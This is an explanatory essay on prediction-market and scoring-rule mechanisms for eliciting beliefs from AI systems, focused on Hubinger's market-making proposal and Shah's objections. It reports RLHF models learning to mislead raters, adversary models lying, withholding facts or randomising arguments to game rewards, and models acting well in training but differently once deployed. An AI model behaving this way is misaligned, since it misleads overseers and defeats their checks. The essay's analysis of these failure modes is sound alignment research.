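# Market-making and prediction-market designs for eliciting beliefs from AI systems

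## Prices, scoring rules and settlement

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. They buy if they think the event is more likely than the price implies and sell if they think it is less likely. The price at which they stop trading serves as a group estimate of the event's probability. Since about 2020, several researchers have proposed using this mechanism to find out what AI systems believe. In some designs, one model forecasts a human judge's verdict while another supplies arguments that may change it. In others, many AI traders bet on a claim. All of these designs are meant for questions where nobody has the ground truth, meaning the actual answer, known independently of the market, the judge and the models.

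The need for such designs comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. A high rating is a fair stand-in for correctness as long as the rater can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when raters often can't. The study gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems, then compared their verdicts with the known solutions. After RLHF the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the model to mislead people, but the training rewarded approval,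 which was easier to get than correctness.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to supervise a system that may be better at a task than its supervisors. Time pressure is one difficulty. Another, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, is that people who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not. Models can help by criticising each other's work, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that these critics sometimes invent flaws, and that larger models, while better critics, also write answers that are harder to criticise. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

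Experts can struggle to grade even claims with definite answers, as a current example from mathematics shows. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had largely written. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it.

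Economists know the same difficulty from the sale of information, where the seller knows something the buyer does not. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which no one lies. A buyer thinks an event is 10% likely. One fact would raise her estimate to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, would lower it to 20%. If she pays for information according to how valuable it looks once she has read it, the seller earns more by revealing only the first fact.

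### Probability as a betting price

Paying for honest beliefs requires a way to measure them. The usual measure is a betting price, an idea that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* puts it, your degree of belief in a claim is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For example, someone who would either buy or sell the bet at 0.7 believes the claim to degree 0.7.

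Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another to avoid a guaranteed loss. A person who pays 0.6 for a bet on a claim and 0.6 for a bet on its negation spends 1.2 and gets back exactly 1, whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. A theorem and its converse show that a person's prices are open to one if and only if they break the laws of probability.

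The definition has well-known weaknesses. A person may refuse to bet, may have a buying price below her selling price, or may bet against her real opinion to exploit somebody else's mistake. The payment therefore has to make the honest price the best one for her to give.

### Why the logarithmic rule makes honesty pay

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a forecaster a score based on the probability she reported and what then happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and as strictly proper if only that report does so.

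Some rules that look sensible reward exaggeration. Suppose a rule pays the reported probability r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false. A forecaster who thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true expects a payment of 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which increases with r, so she does best by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

The logarithmic rule pays ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster with belief p then expects

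p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). It is positive when r is below p, zero when r = p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score is highest only at the honest report. With p = 0.7, the expected score is −0.611 for a report of 0.7, −0.693 for 0.5 and −0.765 for 0.9. (The scores are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Adding a constant to every score would not change which report is best.) The rule penalizes overconfidence severely, and a forecaster who reports 0 for an event that happens gets a score of negative infinity.

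The other common choice is the quadratic, or Brier, rule, which is also strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with Brier scores, and its rival Metaculus uses logarithmic ones. Machine learning uses the same formulas as loss functions, the quantities that training reduces, so a rule designed for paying people carries over easily to models.

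The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cares about the expected payment and has no other stake in the event. A householder who wants insurance against a flood has a reason to over-report its probability, because a higher report pays her more if the flood happens, which is when she needs the money.

### Hanson's market maker

A scoring rule deals with one forecaster at a time, so ten people produce ten numbers. An ordinary betting market produces one number, but it needs people on both sides of each bet. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, explain that people may stay away from a thin market because posting an offer gives away information with little chance of finding a taker. Their remedy is an automated market maker, an algorithm that always quotes a price at which anyone can trade. Its sponsor accepts that it will probably lose some money,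 as payment for the information.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson invented. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes it as a scoring rule that people share in sequence. There is always a current report. Anyone may replace it with a new one, and in doing so agrees to receive the score of the new report and to pay out the score of the old. With the logarithmic rule the difference between the two is

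b × (ln new price − ln old price),

taken on whichever outcome occurs. The number b sets the scale of the market. Since the trader has no control over the old price, the only part of the payoff she can influence is her own score, and the argument for honesty goes through as before: she does best, in expectation, by moving the price to what she believes.

Real markets usually present the same thing as a trade in shares, each paying 1 if its outcome occurs. For a yes-or-no claim, let y and n be the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold. The market maker keeps a cost function

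C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of a "yes" share at any moment is the rate at which C rises as y rises, which works out as

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The two prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities.

Suppose b = 100 and the market opens at 0.5 with no shares sold. A trader who gives the claim a probability of 0.8 buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.8. She buys 138.6 shares and pays 91.6, the amount by which C rises. If the claim is true, her shares pay out 138.6 and she makes a profit of 47.0. If it is false, she loses the 91.6. The short formula gives the same figures, since 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 and 100 ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6. Using her probability of 0.8, her expected profit is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or about 19.3. It would have been 16.7 if she had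 stopped at 0.7, and 14.8 if she had continued to 0.9.

A second trader then moves the price back to 0.6. He loses 28.8 if the claim is true and gains 69.3 if it is false. When the two traders' results are added together, the intermediate price cancels out. The market maker pays 18.2 in total if the claim is true and keeps 22.3 if it is false, just as if one person had moved the price from 0.5 to 0.6. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on a newer market maker, shows that in general the operator's loss is b times the logarithm of the closing price over the opening price, on the outcome that occurs. The loss is largest when the true outcome closes at a price of 1, which comes to 100 ln 2 = 69.3 if the market opened at 0.5. A sponsor therefore knows the maximum loss in advance, however many people trade and however much they know.

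The argument for honesty in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) assumes a myopic trader, one who cares only about the payoff of the present trade. A trader who plans to return might first push the price the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit by correcting it.

### A forecast should not drift

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the expected value of her probability tomorrow. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and knows that a report due tomorrow will move her to either 0.8 or 0.4. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her expected probability tomorrow is 0.6, which matches her probability today. If she thinks there is a 75% chance of moving to 0.8, her expected probability tomorrow is 0.7, so she should already be at 0.7 today. She may know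 that her probability will change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Hanson mentions a version for groups, in which rational people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot predict which way the others will disagree with them.

Language models do not behave this way by default. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a given paper. A second model read the reasoning and scored how strongly it favoured the claim at the start and at the end. If the property held, the starting score would not help to predict the change. In most settings it did help, because models that leaned towards a claim tended to lean further. Where answers were available, the models and methods that drifted more were also less accurate. Noise in the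 scoring would tend to hide this stubbornness. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same test to AI agents, finds that such noise can make a rational agent look as if it over-reacts, which is the opposite error.

Passing the test proves little, since a price that stays at 0.5 forever satisfies the martingale property. The property ties each day's price to the next day's, up to the last value in the chain, so all the earlier prices depend on what determines that last value.

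### What can settle a bet

Settlement is the rule that determines what a bet finally pays. A market can settle at any number v between 0 and 1, paying v times the "true" payoff plus (1 − v) times the "false" payoff. A trader's expected payoff then depends on v only through its expected value, and her best move is to set the price to that expected value. This holds wherever v comes from, so the same design works with many sources of v, but it also rewards traders for predicting v when v is a poor guide to the truth.

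When a market settles on an observed outcome, v is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability of the event. Prediction markets earned their good reputation on questions of this kind. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, whose prices on US presidential elections beat major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and a set of markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. Election results and sales figures arrive on a known date, and traders can't dispute them.

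If a judge settles the market instead, v is the probability the judge gives after reading all the arguments, and the price tracks the judge's expected conclusion. If every trader knows that a claim is true but also knows that the judge will end at 0.2, good forecasting takes the price to 0.2. The trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8 makes 5.4 if the judge ends at 0.7 and loses 8.5 if the judge ends at 0.6, whether or not the claim is true. The usefulness of such a price depends on how good the judge's conclusions become as the arguments accumulate.

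*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes settling a market by paying most traders according to its last report, because the last trader has seen the most information. The price then tracks what later traders will report. This is informative if they report what they know, but traders may also reach an uninformative equilibrium in which everyone makes the same report regardless of what they know.

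A proof can settle a bet on a mathematical claim. The bet pays 1 if someone proves the claim and 0 if someone disproves it, and a computer can check the proof if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof, which leaves more than half for human readers to check. A checked proof settles a bet about as firmly as possible, but a true statement may go unproved for decades or forever. If the market closes at a deadline and pays 0 on anything still unproved, the price tracks the chance that someone finds a proof by then, which can be far lower than the chance that the statement is true.

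Some bets can never be settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* record the objection that a fair price measures the probability that a claim is true and that the prize gets paid. For most bets, this is the same as the probability that the claim is true. But if no one can ever verify the claim, the bet cannot elicit a probability, because a share that will never pay is worth nothing to hold, however sure the holder is. The Dutch book argument doesn't help either, because it assumes that one of the two bets will pay out. Any price above zero then reflects the hope of reselling the share, or is just the market maker's opening price.

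## Training one model to predict a judge and another to change the judge's mind

If a market settles on what a judge concludes after hearing arguments, someone has to supply those arguments. In *AI safety via market making*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed training a language model to do this. His design trains two models together. The predictor forecasts what a human judge will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and the adversary writes arguments intended to change that forecast. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The post reports no experiments.

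### The training loop

In the simplest version the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the predictor quotes a probability for "yes". This quote plays the part of the market price. The procedure for one question runs as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question, together with any arguments so far, and quotes a probability. On the first pass there are no arguments.
2. The adversary reads the same material and writes an argument. It can also query the predictor, so it can find out how the predictor responds to other texts before it commits to one.
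3. The argument joins the transcript and the loop returns to the first step. It ends when the quote stops moving, or after a set number of passes.
4. The judge reads the question and the whole transcript and gives her final judgment, which is also a probability.
5. The training algorithm compares the quotes with the final judgment and with one another, and updates both models.

Hubinger at first showed the adversary only the current quote. He later amended the post to let the adversary make any kind of query to the predictor, so that it can cite the predictor's answers to other questions in its arguments.

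The judge gives a verdict only once per question, at the end. Until then, the adversary earns its reward by moving the predictor's estimate of her verdict, so nobody has to ask her after each argument whether she has changed her mind. This saves a lot of human time, but it also rewards the adversary for arguments that move the predictor and would not move the judge, until further training corrects the predictor.

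A user of the finished system asks a question and gets the predictor's first quote, without seeing any arguments. The arguments are used only during training, to teach the predictor what a judge tends to conclude after hearing them. Hubinger hopes that, in the limit of training, the first quote will already match what the judge would think after seeing all the relevant information. He thinks the adversary will be of little use by then, because the predictor keeps learning from the adversary's arguments and the adversary's target keeps shifting.

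### The two losses

Each model needs its own loss. Let p be a quote and h the judge's final judgment. Written as a formula, Hubinger's description of the predictor's task leads to the cross-entropy

−h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p).

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed and its two outcomes weighted by h. Each quote in the transcript has its own loss, computed with the same h. The loss is lowest when p equals h. If the predictor can't tell what the judge will conclude, its expected loss is lowest when p equals the expected value of h.

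For the adversary, the description leads to a loss on each argument of

−|next quote − current quote|,

so the reward is the size of the change, whichever way the quote moves. (An example in the discussion under Hubinger's post likewise counts a swing of 0.5 as a reward of 0.5.) The last argument has no next quote to compare with. Hubinger suggests either putting the judge's final judgment in its place or running the predictor once more. The final judgment is good enough for reinforcement learning, which needs only a number as the reward. The extra run suits training methods that calculate how a small change in the argument would alter the reward, since they can trace that effect through a model but not through a person.

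Suppose a judge has to estimate the probability that a program is free of security flaws, without time to read the code. The predictor quotes 0.5. The adversary points out that the program passed 10,000 tests, and the quote rises to 0.8. The adversary then points out that none of the tests used input from outside the company, which is where attacks would come from, and the quote falls to 0.3. A third argument leaves the quote at 0.3. The judge reads all three arguments and also settles on 0.3.

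| Quote | Predictor's loss | Argument that follows | Adversary's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | The program passed 10,000 tests | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | No test used outside input | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | Nothing new | 0 |

The third quote is perfect but still has a loss of 0.61, because the judge is still unsure and no quote can have a lower loss against a final judgment of 0.3. Training can remove only the loss above 0.61, which is 0.08 for the first quote and 0.58 for the second.

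The predictor takes a large loss for quoting 0.8, though that quote might seem reasonable to someone who has heard only about the tests. Its task is to forecast the judge's view after the whole transcript, including arguments the adversary hasn't written yet. After enough questions like this, it should learn that good news about tests often precedes bad news about what the tests left out, and raise its quote less in response to the good news. A predictor that had learned this perfectly would quote 0.3 from the start and stay there, and the adversary would earn no reward. Whether training can reach and stay in this state is disputed.

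The adversary in this example argues for both sides because it has no position to defend. After it has pushed the quote up to 0.8, it gains the most by pushing it back down.

### Profit from moving the price

Hubinger explains the adversary's reward with the example of a trader who can influence the event she is betting on. She can buy or sell at the market price p, and her budget is too small to move that price. She can also take an action that changes the event's probability from p to q.

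If q is higher than p, she buys "yes" shares and then acts. Each dollar buys 1/p shares, and each share is now worth q on average, so her expected return is

(q − p)/p.

If q is lower than p, she buys "no" shares at 1 − p, and her expected return is

(p − q)/(1 − p).

In both cases she does best by moving the probability as far as she can, but equal shifts up and down don't earn the same return. Starting from a price of 0.4, raising the probability by 0.3 to 0.7 returns 75%, while lowering it by 0.3 to 0.1 returns only 50%. This is because a "yes" share costs 40 cents and a "no" share costs 60, so the same budget buys fewer "no" shares.

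The training rule drops this asymmetry and rewards the adversary only for the size of the move. Hubinger remarks that the trader's return looks a lot like distance with a different slope on each side, which is roughly accurate near a price of 0.5 but not near 0 or 1. In the program example, a trader would make 60% on the move from 0.5 to 0.8 and 250% on the move from 0.8 to 0.3, whereas the adversary's rewards are 0.3 and 0.5. An adversary that earned the trader's returns would have a much stronger incentive to look for arguments that overturn confident quotes.

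In ordinary markets, it is fraud to bet on an event and then manipulate it. A footballer who bets against his own team and then deliberately misses a penalty makes money, but the price becomes less useful to everyone else. In Hubinger's design, the bet is about the judge's conclusion, the actions that change it are arguments, and the developer wants the trader to find them. If the trader looks for a profitable action and the price still doesn't move, Hubinger takes the price to be approximately the probability the event would have after all the available actions, including those nobody has carried out. In the judge's case, the price would estimate her reflective equilibrium, the view she would hold once no further argument would change it.

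He says the analogy fails only in that the loop runs for a limited number of passes, while a market can stay open. If the loop always continues until the quote settles, he argues, no single further argument should move the quote much, because the adversary would already have chosen that argument. This assumes the adversary is good at finding such arguments.

### Buying the truth from a liar

The idea of paying for changed minds predates the idea of training models this way. In *how to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace considers a buyer who needs an expert's knowledge but can't tell whether the expert is honest. She proposes paying the expert every time the buyer changes her mind on the question within a given period.

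If the expert stops while the buyer still believes the wrong answer, and he has evidence that would correct her, he misses a payment he could have earned by handing it over. His most profitable plan therefore leaves the buyer with the correct conclusion, though she may not have seen all the evidence. The argument assumes that the complete evidence points to the truth. Grace thinks the buyer doesn't have to follow the evidence reliably, as long as there is some chance that the complete evidence would change the buyer's mind.

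Grace also points out that the buyer can avoid paying by listening to everything and never officially changing her mind. Hubinger's version measures a changed mind by the predictor's quote instead of by what the buyer reports. A predictor that keeps its quote fixed incurs a loss whenever the judge's final belief differs from that quote.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, raised a more serious objection. According to Hubinger, Christiano eventually decided that Grace's scheme was untenable because a liar who cares about his total earnings would split his information into arbitrarily small pieces.

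If the payment is the size of each change, as in Hubinger's design, the liar can earn more by handing over facts one at a time. Suppose the buyer starts with a probability of 0.5, and the liar has a large file of small facts. Each fact moves her probability up or down by 0.1, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 1. If he hands over the whole file at once, her probability moves by 0.5 and he earns 0.5. If he hands over one fact at a time, she needs 25 of them on average to reach 0 or 1, and he earns 2.5. If each fact moves her probability by only 0.01, she needs 2,500 and he earns 25. The buyer makes no mistakes, and she can never predict which way her probability will move. She ends up equally well informed in all three cases, but the amount she pays grows without limit as the facts get smaller.

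The extra money comes from reversals in the quote. When every fact points the same way, three steps of 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.8 earn as much as a single step of 0.3. In the program example, the two facts point in opposite directions. Presenting them together would move the quote from 0.5 to 0.3 and earn 0.2, but presenting them one after the other earns 0.8.

Hubinger's remedy is a myopic adversary, which optimizes only for the current step. It gains nothing by saving facts for later, so it should put everything that pushes the quote in its chosen direction into a single argument. This prevents the slow release of small facts, but it doesn't make each argument balanced. At the first step of the example, the test results alone earn 0.3 and the full story earns 0.2, so a myopic adversary presents the test results alone. It supplies the missing context at the next step, when doing so earns the most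 reward. The judge gets a fair picture only if the loop runs long enough for that second argument to appear.

Hubinger counts the need for myopia in the proposal's favour. He thinks nearly every approach to training advanced systems needs some form of myopia, and he suspects that the form market making needs is considerably easier to check, though he offers no test of this. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that cared about rewards beyond the current episode might behave well during training so that its developers deploy it, and behave differently afterwards. To rule this out, an overseer would have to establish how far ahead the model plans and whether its planning extends past the end of the episode. In market making, the model shouldn't plan across steps at all, so an overseer only has to detect whether it does. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger also accepts that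 rewarding each step separately only avoids encouraging long-range planning and doesn't guarantee that the trained model will do none, so he would add further checks to the training.

### Questioning the author of an argument

A myopic adversary can still lie. The 10,000 tests may never have happened, and the judge may be unable to check. Hubinger therefore borrows cross-examination from research on AI debate. The system saves a copy of the adversary each time it writes an argument. On later passes, the adversary can question that copy or examine its internal workings with whatever tools researchers have. If the copy contradicts itself about the tests, the next argument can say so. The predictor should then disregard the claim, and the adversary is rewarded for the argument that made the quote fall.

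A myopic adversary has already received its reward of 0.3 for a lie by the time the next argument arrives, so exposing the lie doesn't directly penalize it. But after training on many similar claims that were refuted before the judge's final belief was recorded, the predictor stops changing its prediction in response to them, and such lies no longer earn a reward. Lying may therefore be well rewarded early in training. Lies that cross-examination never exposes continue to earn rewards, and Hubinger can only hope that there are none.

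### Answers in words

A user may not be able to do much with a system that outputs only a probability, because it gives no reasons and Hubinger expects it to be wrong at least some of the time. He therefore extends the design to questions with answers of any kind, such as "Why did the machine stop?" The predictor gives a probability distribution over all the texts that the judge might write as her final answer. Language models are well suited to this because they assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, given what came before. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

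The loop stays the same, except that the judge finishes by writing an answer. The predictor's loss on each pass is now the negative logarithm of the probability it gave her answer. If she writes "a worn cable", and the predictor had given those words a probability of 0.1 before an argument and 0.5 after it, the two losses are 2.30 and 0.69. Because the prediction is no longer a single number, the size of the shift the adversary causes can be measured by how badly the predictor's old distribution predicts answers drawn from its new one. The adversary is then rewarded most for raising the probability of an answer to which the predictor had given a low probability. After training, the developer can sample answers from the predictor, and these should resemble what the judge would say after hearing every argument.

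Comparing texts introduces a problem that the yes-or-no version avoids, because different strings, such as "a worn cable" and "the cable had worn through", can have the same meaning. An adversary could earn some reward by changing how the judge is likely to phrase her answer without changing her opinion, and the predictor would have to forecast her style as well as her opinion.

Later papers also look beyond yes-or-no questions. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the loop on tasks with two possible answers. For broader tasks they suggest, as Hubinger did, replacing the single probability with a distribution. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise the scheme to any decision and calculate the reward for each argument at the end, when all the other arguments are known.

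### How the target differs from that of debate

*Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2023 survey, classes market making as a variant of debate, in which two AI debaters defend rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. On yes-or-no questions, both methods are meant to find roughly what the judge would believe after hearing the best case for each side. They differ when a question has many possible answers. If a machine could have stopped for any of five reasons, a debate shows the judge the arguments for the two most convincing explanations, while market making is meant to find what she would believe after hearing every argument that might persuade her, including those for the other three. Hubinger therefore thinks that market making's result should be closer to the judge's reflective equilibrium. But the wider search also takes in more misleading arguments, and he acknowledges that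 both methods can settle on a false answer if the judge finds some false arguments more convincing than the true ones.

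## What a stable prediction shows, and when there is none

Hubinger's loop ends when the predictor's prediction stops changing. *AI safety via market making* treats this stable prediction as roughly the judge's view after every possible argument, because the adversary would have used any persuasive argument it had left. This is right only if training reaches a stable prediction and that prediction is useful, and commenters on the post disputed both conditions.

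A stable prediction shows only that no single further argument would move it much. Some arguments work only in pairs. For example, a lemma may not change the judge's belief until she sees the proof that uses it. An adversary rewarded at each step gets nothing for a lemma that leaves the prediction unchanged. The predictor could learn to react to the lemma if it had seen the finished proof in training, but the adversary has no reason to start that proof.

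### Why a foreseen argument earns nothing

Hubinger doesn't prove that the quote will settle. One case follows from the martingale property by a short derivation that isn't in his post.

Call a predictor calibrated if its quote always equals the expected final judgment, given what it knows. Let h be the final judgment, p the current quote and p′ the quote after the adversary's next argument. Then

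p = E[h | transcript so far],

p′ = E[h | transcript so far and the next argument],

where E[h | …] means the expected value of h given what follows the bar. By the martingale property, the average of p′ over all the arguments that might come next is p. Now suppose the predictor can work out exactly which argument comes next, because it knows everything the adversary knows and the adversary always responds to the same transcript in the same way. Then there is only one possible p′, so p′ = p. The adversary's reward, |p′ − p|, is zero. The same holds on every later pass, so the quote never moves from its opening value.

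In the program example, this is the predictor that quotes 0.3 from the start, having already priced in both arguments.

The derivation doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or whether the judge judges well. An adversary that gives the same misleading argument every time also produces a stable quote. Stability is evidence that the predictor can predict what its adversary will argue and how its judge will respond.

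The adversary can therefore earn a reward only when the predictor can't anticipate its arguments, either because the adversary has information the predictor lacks or because it varies its arguments at random. The upward and downward moves it causes still cancel out on average, but it is rewarded for the size of each move, whatever the direction. If training gives both models the same information, the adversary can earn a reward only by varying its arguments at random.

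The main objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was that if the predictor ever stably reported the truth, the adversary would never earn anything. The adversary could do better, he argued, by randomising its arguments so that the predictor couldn't know which ones the judge would see.

### Counting coins

In Shah's example, N coins lie on a table. Both models can see all of them, but the judge sees only the coins the adversary shows her, one per argument. She has to say how many are heads, and she answers with the number of heads she has seen plus half the number of unseen coins. This is a sensible estimate if the adversary picks coins at random.

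Suppose there are 100 coins, 60 of them heads, and the loop has room for ten arguments. If the adversary shows ten coins at random, the judge sees six heads on average and counts the other 90 coins as 45 heads, so her expected answer is 51. A calibrated predictor opens at 51. Its quote rises by 0.36 if the first coin is a head and falls by 0.55 if it is a tail. Over ten coins the adversary earns about 4.6 on average, measured in heads.

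If the adversary instead always picks heads, the judge sees ten heads and answers 55. The predictor learns this, opens at 55 and doesn't move, so the adversary earns nothing. This quote is completely stable, but it is five below the correct answer of 60. No choice of ten coins can make this judge answer above 55, so a predictor that forecasts her correctly will never report 60.

Shah acknowledges that a judge with a cleverer rule for interpreting the coins could avoid the problem, but he doesn't think it's reasonable to assume that people would find such a rule for every question they might want to ask.

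A longer loop lets the judge see every coin, but Shah suspected that this wouldn't be enough either. With 100 passes, an adversary that shows a new coin on each pass leads the judge to answer 60, so the trained predictor quotes 60 throughout and the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary instead shows a random new coin with probability one half on each pass and otherwise says nothing, the judge sees about 50 coins, of which 30 are heads. She counts the other 50 as 25 heads, so her expected answer is 55, and the predictor opens there. On the first pass, a coin moves this quote up or down by 0.25 and silence lowers it by 0.05, so the adversary earns 0.15 on average. It earns more by withholding some coins than by showing them all, and the predictor ends up five heads short of the truth.

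Shah wasn't certain that training would go this way. He thought there might instead be a stable state that is a mixture, in which the adversary keeps varying its arguments and the predictor gives the true answer only some of the time.

### Which effects a myopic adversary ignores

Hubinger replied that an adversary that withholds coins in this way isn't myopic. A myopic adversary, as Hubinger uses the term, takes the predictor as given and chooses the argument that earns the most on the current step. Staying silent once earns a reward only because the predictor has learned from earlier training that the adversary is sometimes silent. An adversary that stays silent for this reason is taking into account how its policy affected the predictor's past training.

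He compares the two readings of myopia to two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence of. Shah's adversary resembles an evidential reasoner, since it treats its silence as evidence of what the predictor has come to expect. Hubinger wants a causal reasoner, in this scheme and more generally, because he thinks a myopic system that takes such correlations into account could still deceive its developers, whereas a fully causal one couldn't.

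His definition does remove the incentive in the long version of the example if there are more than 100 passes. If the predictor expects the adversary to show any skipped coin later, skipping one doesn't move the quote, so it earns nothing. (With exactly 100 passes, the adversary has no later chance to show the coin, so skipping it lowers the quote by 0.1.) But showing the coin earns nothing either, so the adversary has no reason to stay in the truthful state or to leave it. If it stops showing coins, the judge's answers will fall, and the predictor's quote will fall with them.

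In the short version, causal myopia doesn't help. Shah and Hubinger don't work this case out, but it follows from the two losses. Suppose there are ten passes again, and on each pass the adversary shows a head with probability s and a tail otherwise. The judge's expected answer is 45 + 10s, and the trained predictor opens there. A head then raises the quote by 1 − s, and a tail lowers it by s. If the adversary shows heads 70% of the time, a tail moves the quote by 0.7 and a head by only 0.3, so training pushes the adversary towards tails. If it shows mostly tails, training pushes it back towards heads. Heads and tails move the quote equally only at s = 0.5, where the predictor opens at 50. It would open at 50 whether the table held 60 heads or 20, so the quote carries no information about the coins. The adversary takes the predictor as given on every step, as Hubinger asks.

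Shah responded to Hubinger's definition by asking how anyone would train such an adversary. Rewarding each step separately doesn't guarantee causal myopia, as Hubinger accepted, so training would need a further constraint to push towards it.

The constraint in Hubinger's post is a form of oversight by the predictor. Developers would give the predictor access to the internal workings of both models and train it on questions about oversight as well as ordinary ones. It would then forecast whether a judge would conclude that each model is behaving myopically, and its answer would enter both models' losses. Hubinger hopes the oversight will improve as the predictor does, but this relies on the predictor's answers to very hard questions while its ability to settle on good answers is still in doubt. He described it as unknown whether such a combination of checks would work.

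The predictor must also be myopic. The adversary reads the quote before arguing, so a quote can influence the judgment it is meant to forecast. A predictor that took this into account might choose quotes that make the judge easier to predict. In a footnote, Hubinger says the check for myopia must rule out such predictors.

Shah thought the proposal failed because it lacked a training method. He guessed that even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration, the scheme would not teach the predictor to report the true number of coins. He contrasted it with debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss. He thought one could prove that training a model against itself leads to an equilibrium in games of that type. Market making doesn't fit that framework, because the adversary optimizes one step at a time while its arguments change the situation it faces on the next. No standard learning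 theorem covers this case. Shah and Hubinger both said they would like to see experiments.

### False arguments and cross-examination

Training can settle on a wrong prediction if a false argument persuades the judge more than any reply to it. Hubinger isn't sure a model would give good answers even if it reported exactly what the judge would say at the end.

Shah gives an example of such an argument. The judge has to estimate the sum of 100 numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. The adversary claims to have picked two of the numbers at random and got 20 and 30, and argues that the average should therefore be about 25 and the sum about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest. If this moves the judge at all from the right answer, the adversary has an incentive to say it.

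Hubinger replied that the judge's confusion can be temporary. If another argument would undo the effect, the predictor will learn to account for that argument, and its prediction will stop moving in response to the trick, which is then no longer rewarded. Shah pointed out that this works only if the transcript is long enough to hold all the necessary replies. A false claim made in one line may take many lines to refute, and the coin example shows how wrong a judge can be when the transcript is too short.

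Hubinger's remedy, cross-examination, is well suited to the sampling trick. A later adversary can ask the saved copy how it chose the two numbers, or look for signs in its internal workings that it knew they were unusually large. The reward for exposing a lie is the size of the correction, so exposing a larger lie earns a larger reward.

Cross-examination targets statements that the adversary knows to be false. An adversary that shows ten heads without saying how it chose them hasn't lied, and neither has one that makes an honest mistake and repeats it consistently under questioning. The predictor, which is the model developers would deploy, isn't cross-examined at all. Hubinger acknowledges that questioning adversaries does nothing to stop the predictor from becoming deceptive, so he adds oversight.

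### How well people judge

Whether a prediction stabilizes, and what it shows if it does, depends on how people respond to arguments they can't fully check. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on people overseeing a model they knew was usually right. The experiments are relevant to market making because they measured both the value of questioning a model and the effect of hearing arguments for both sides.

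In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. After the conversations, people were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

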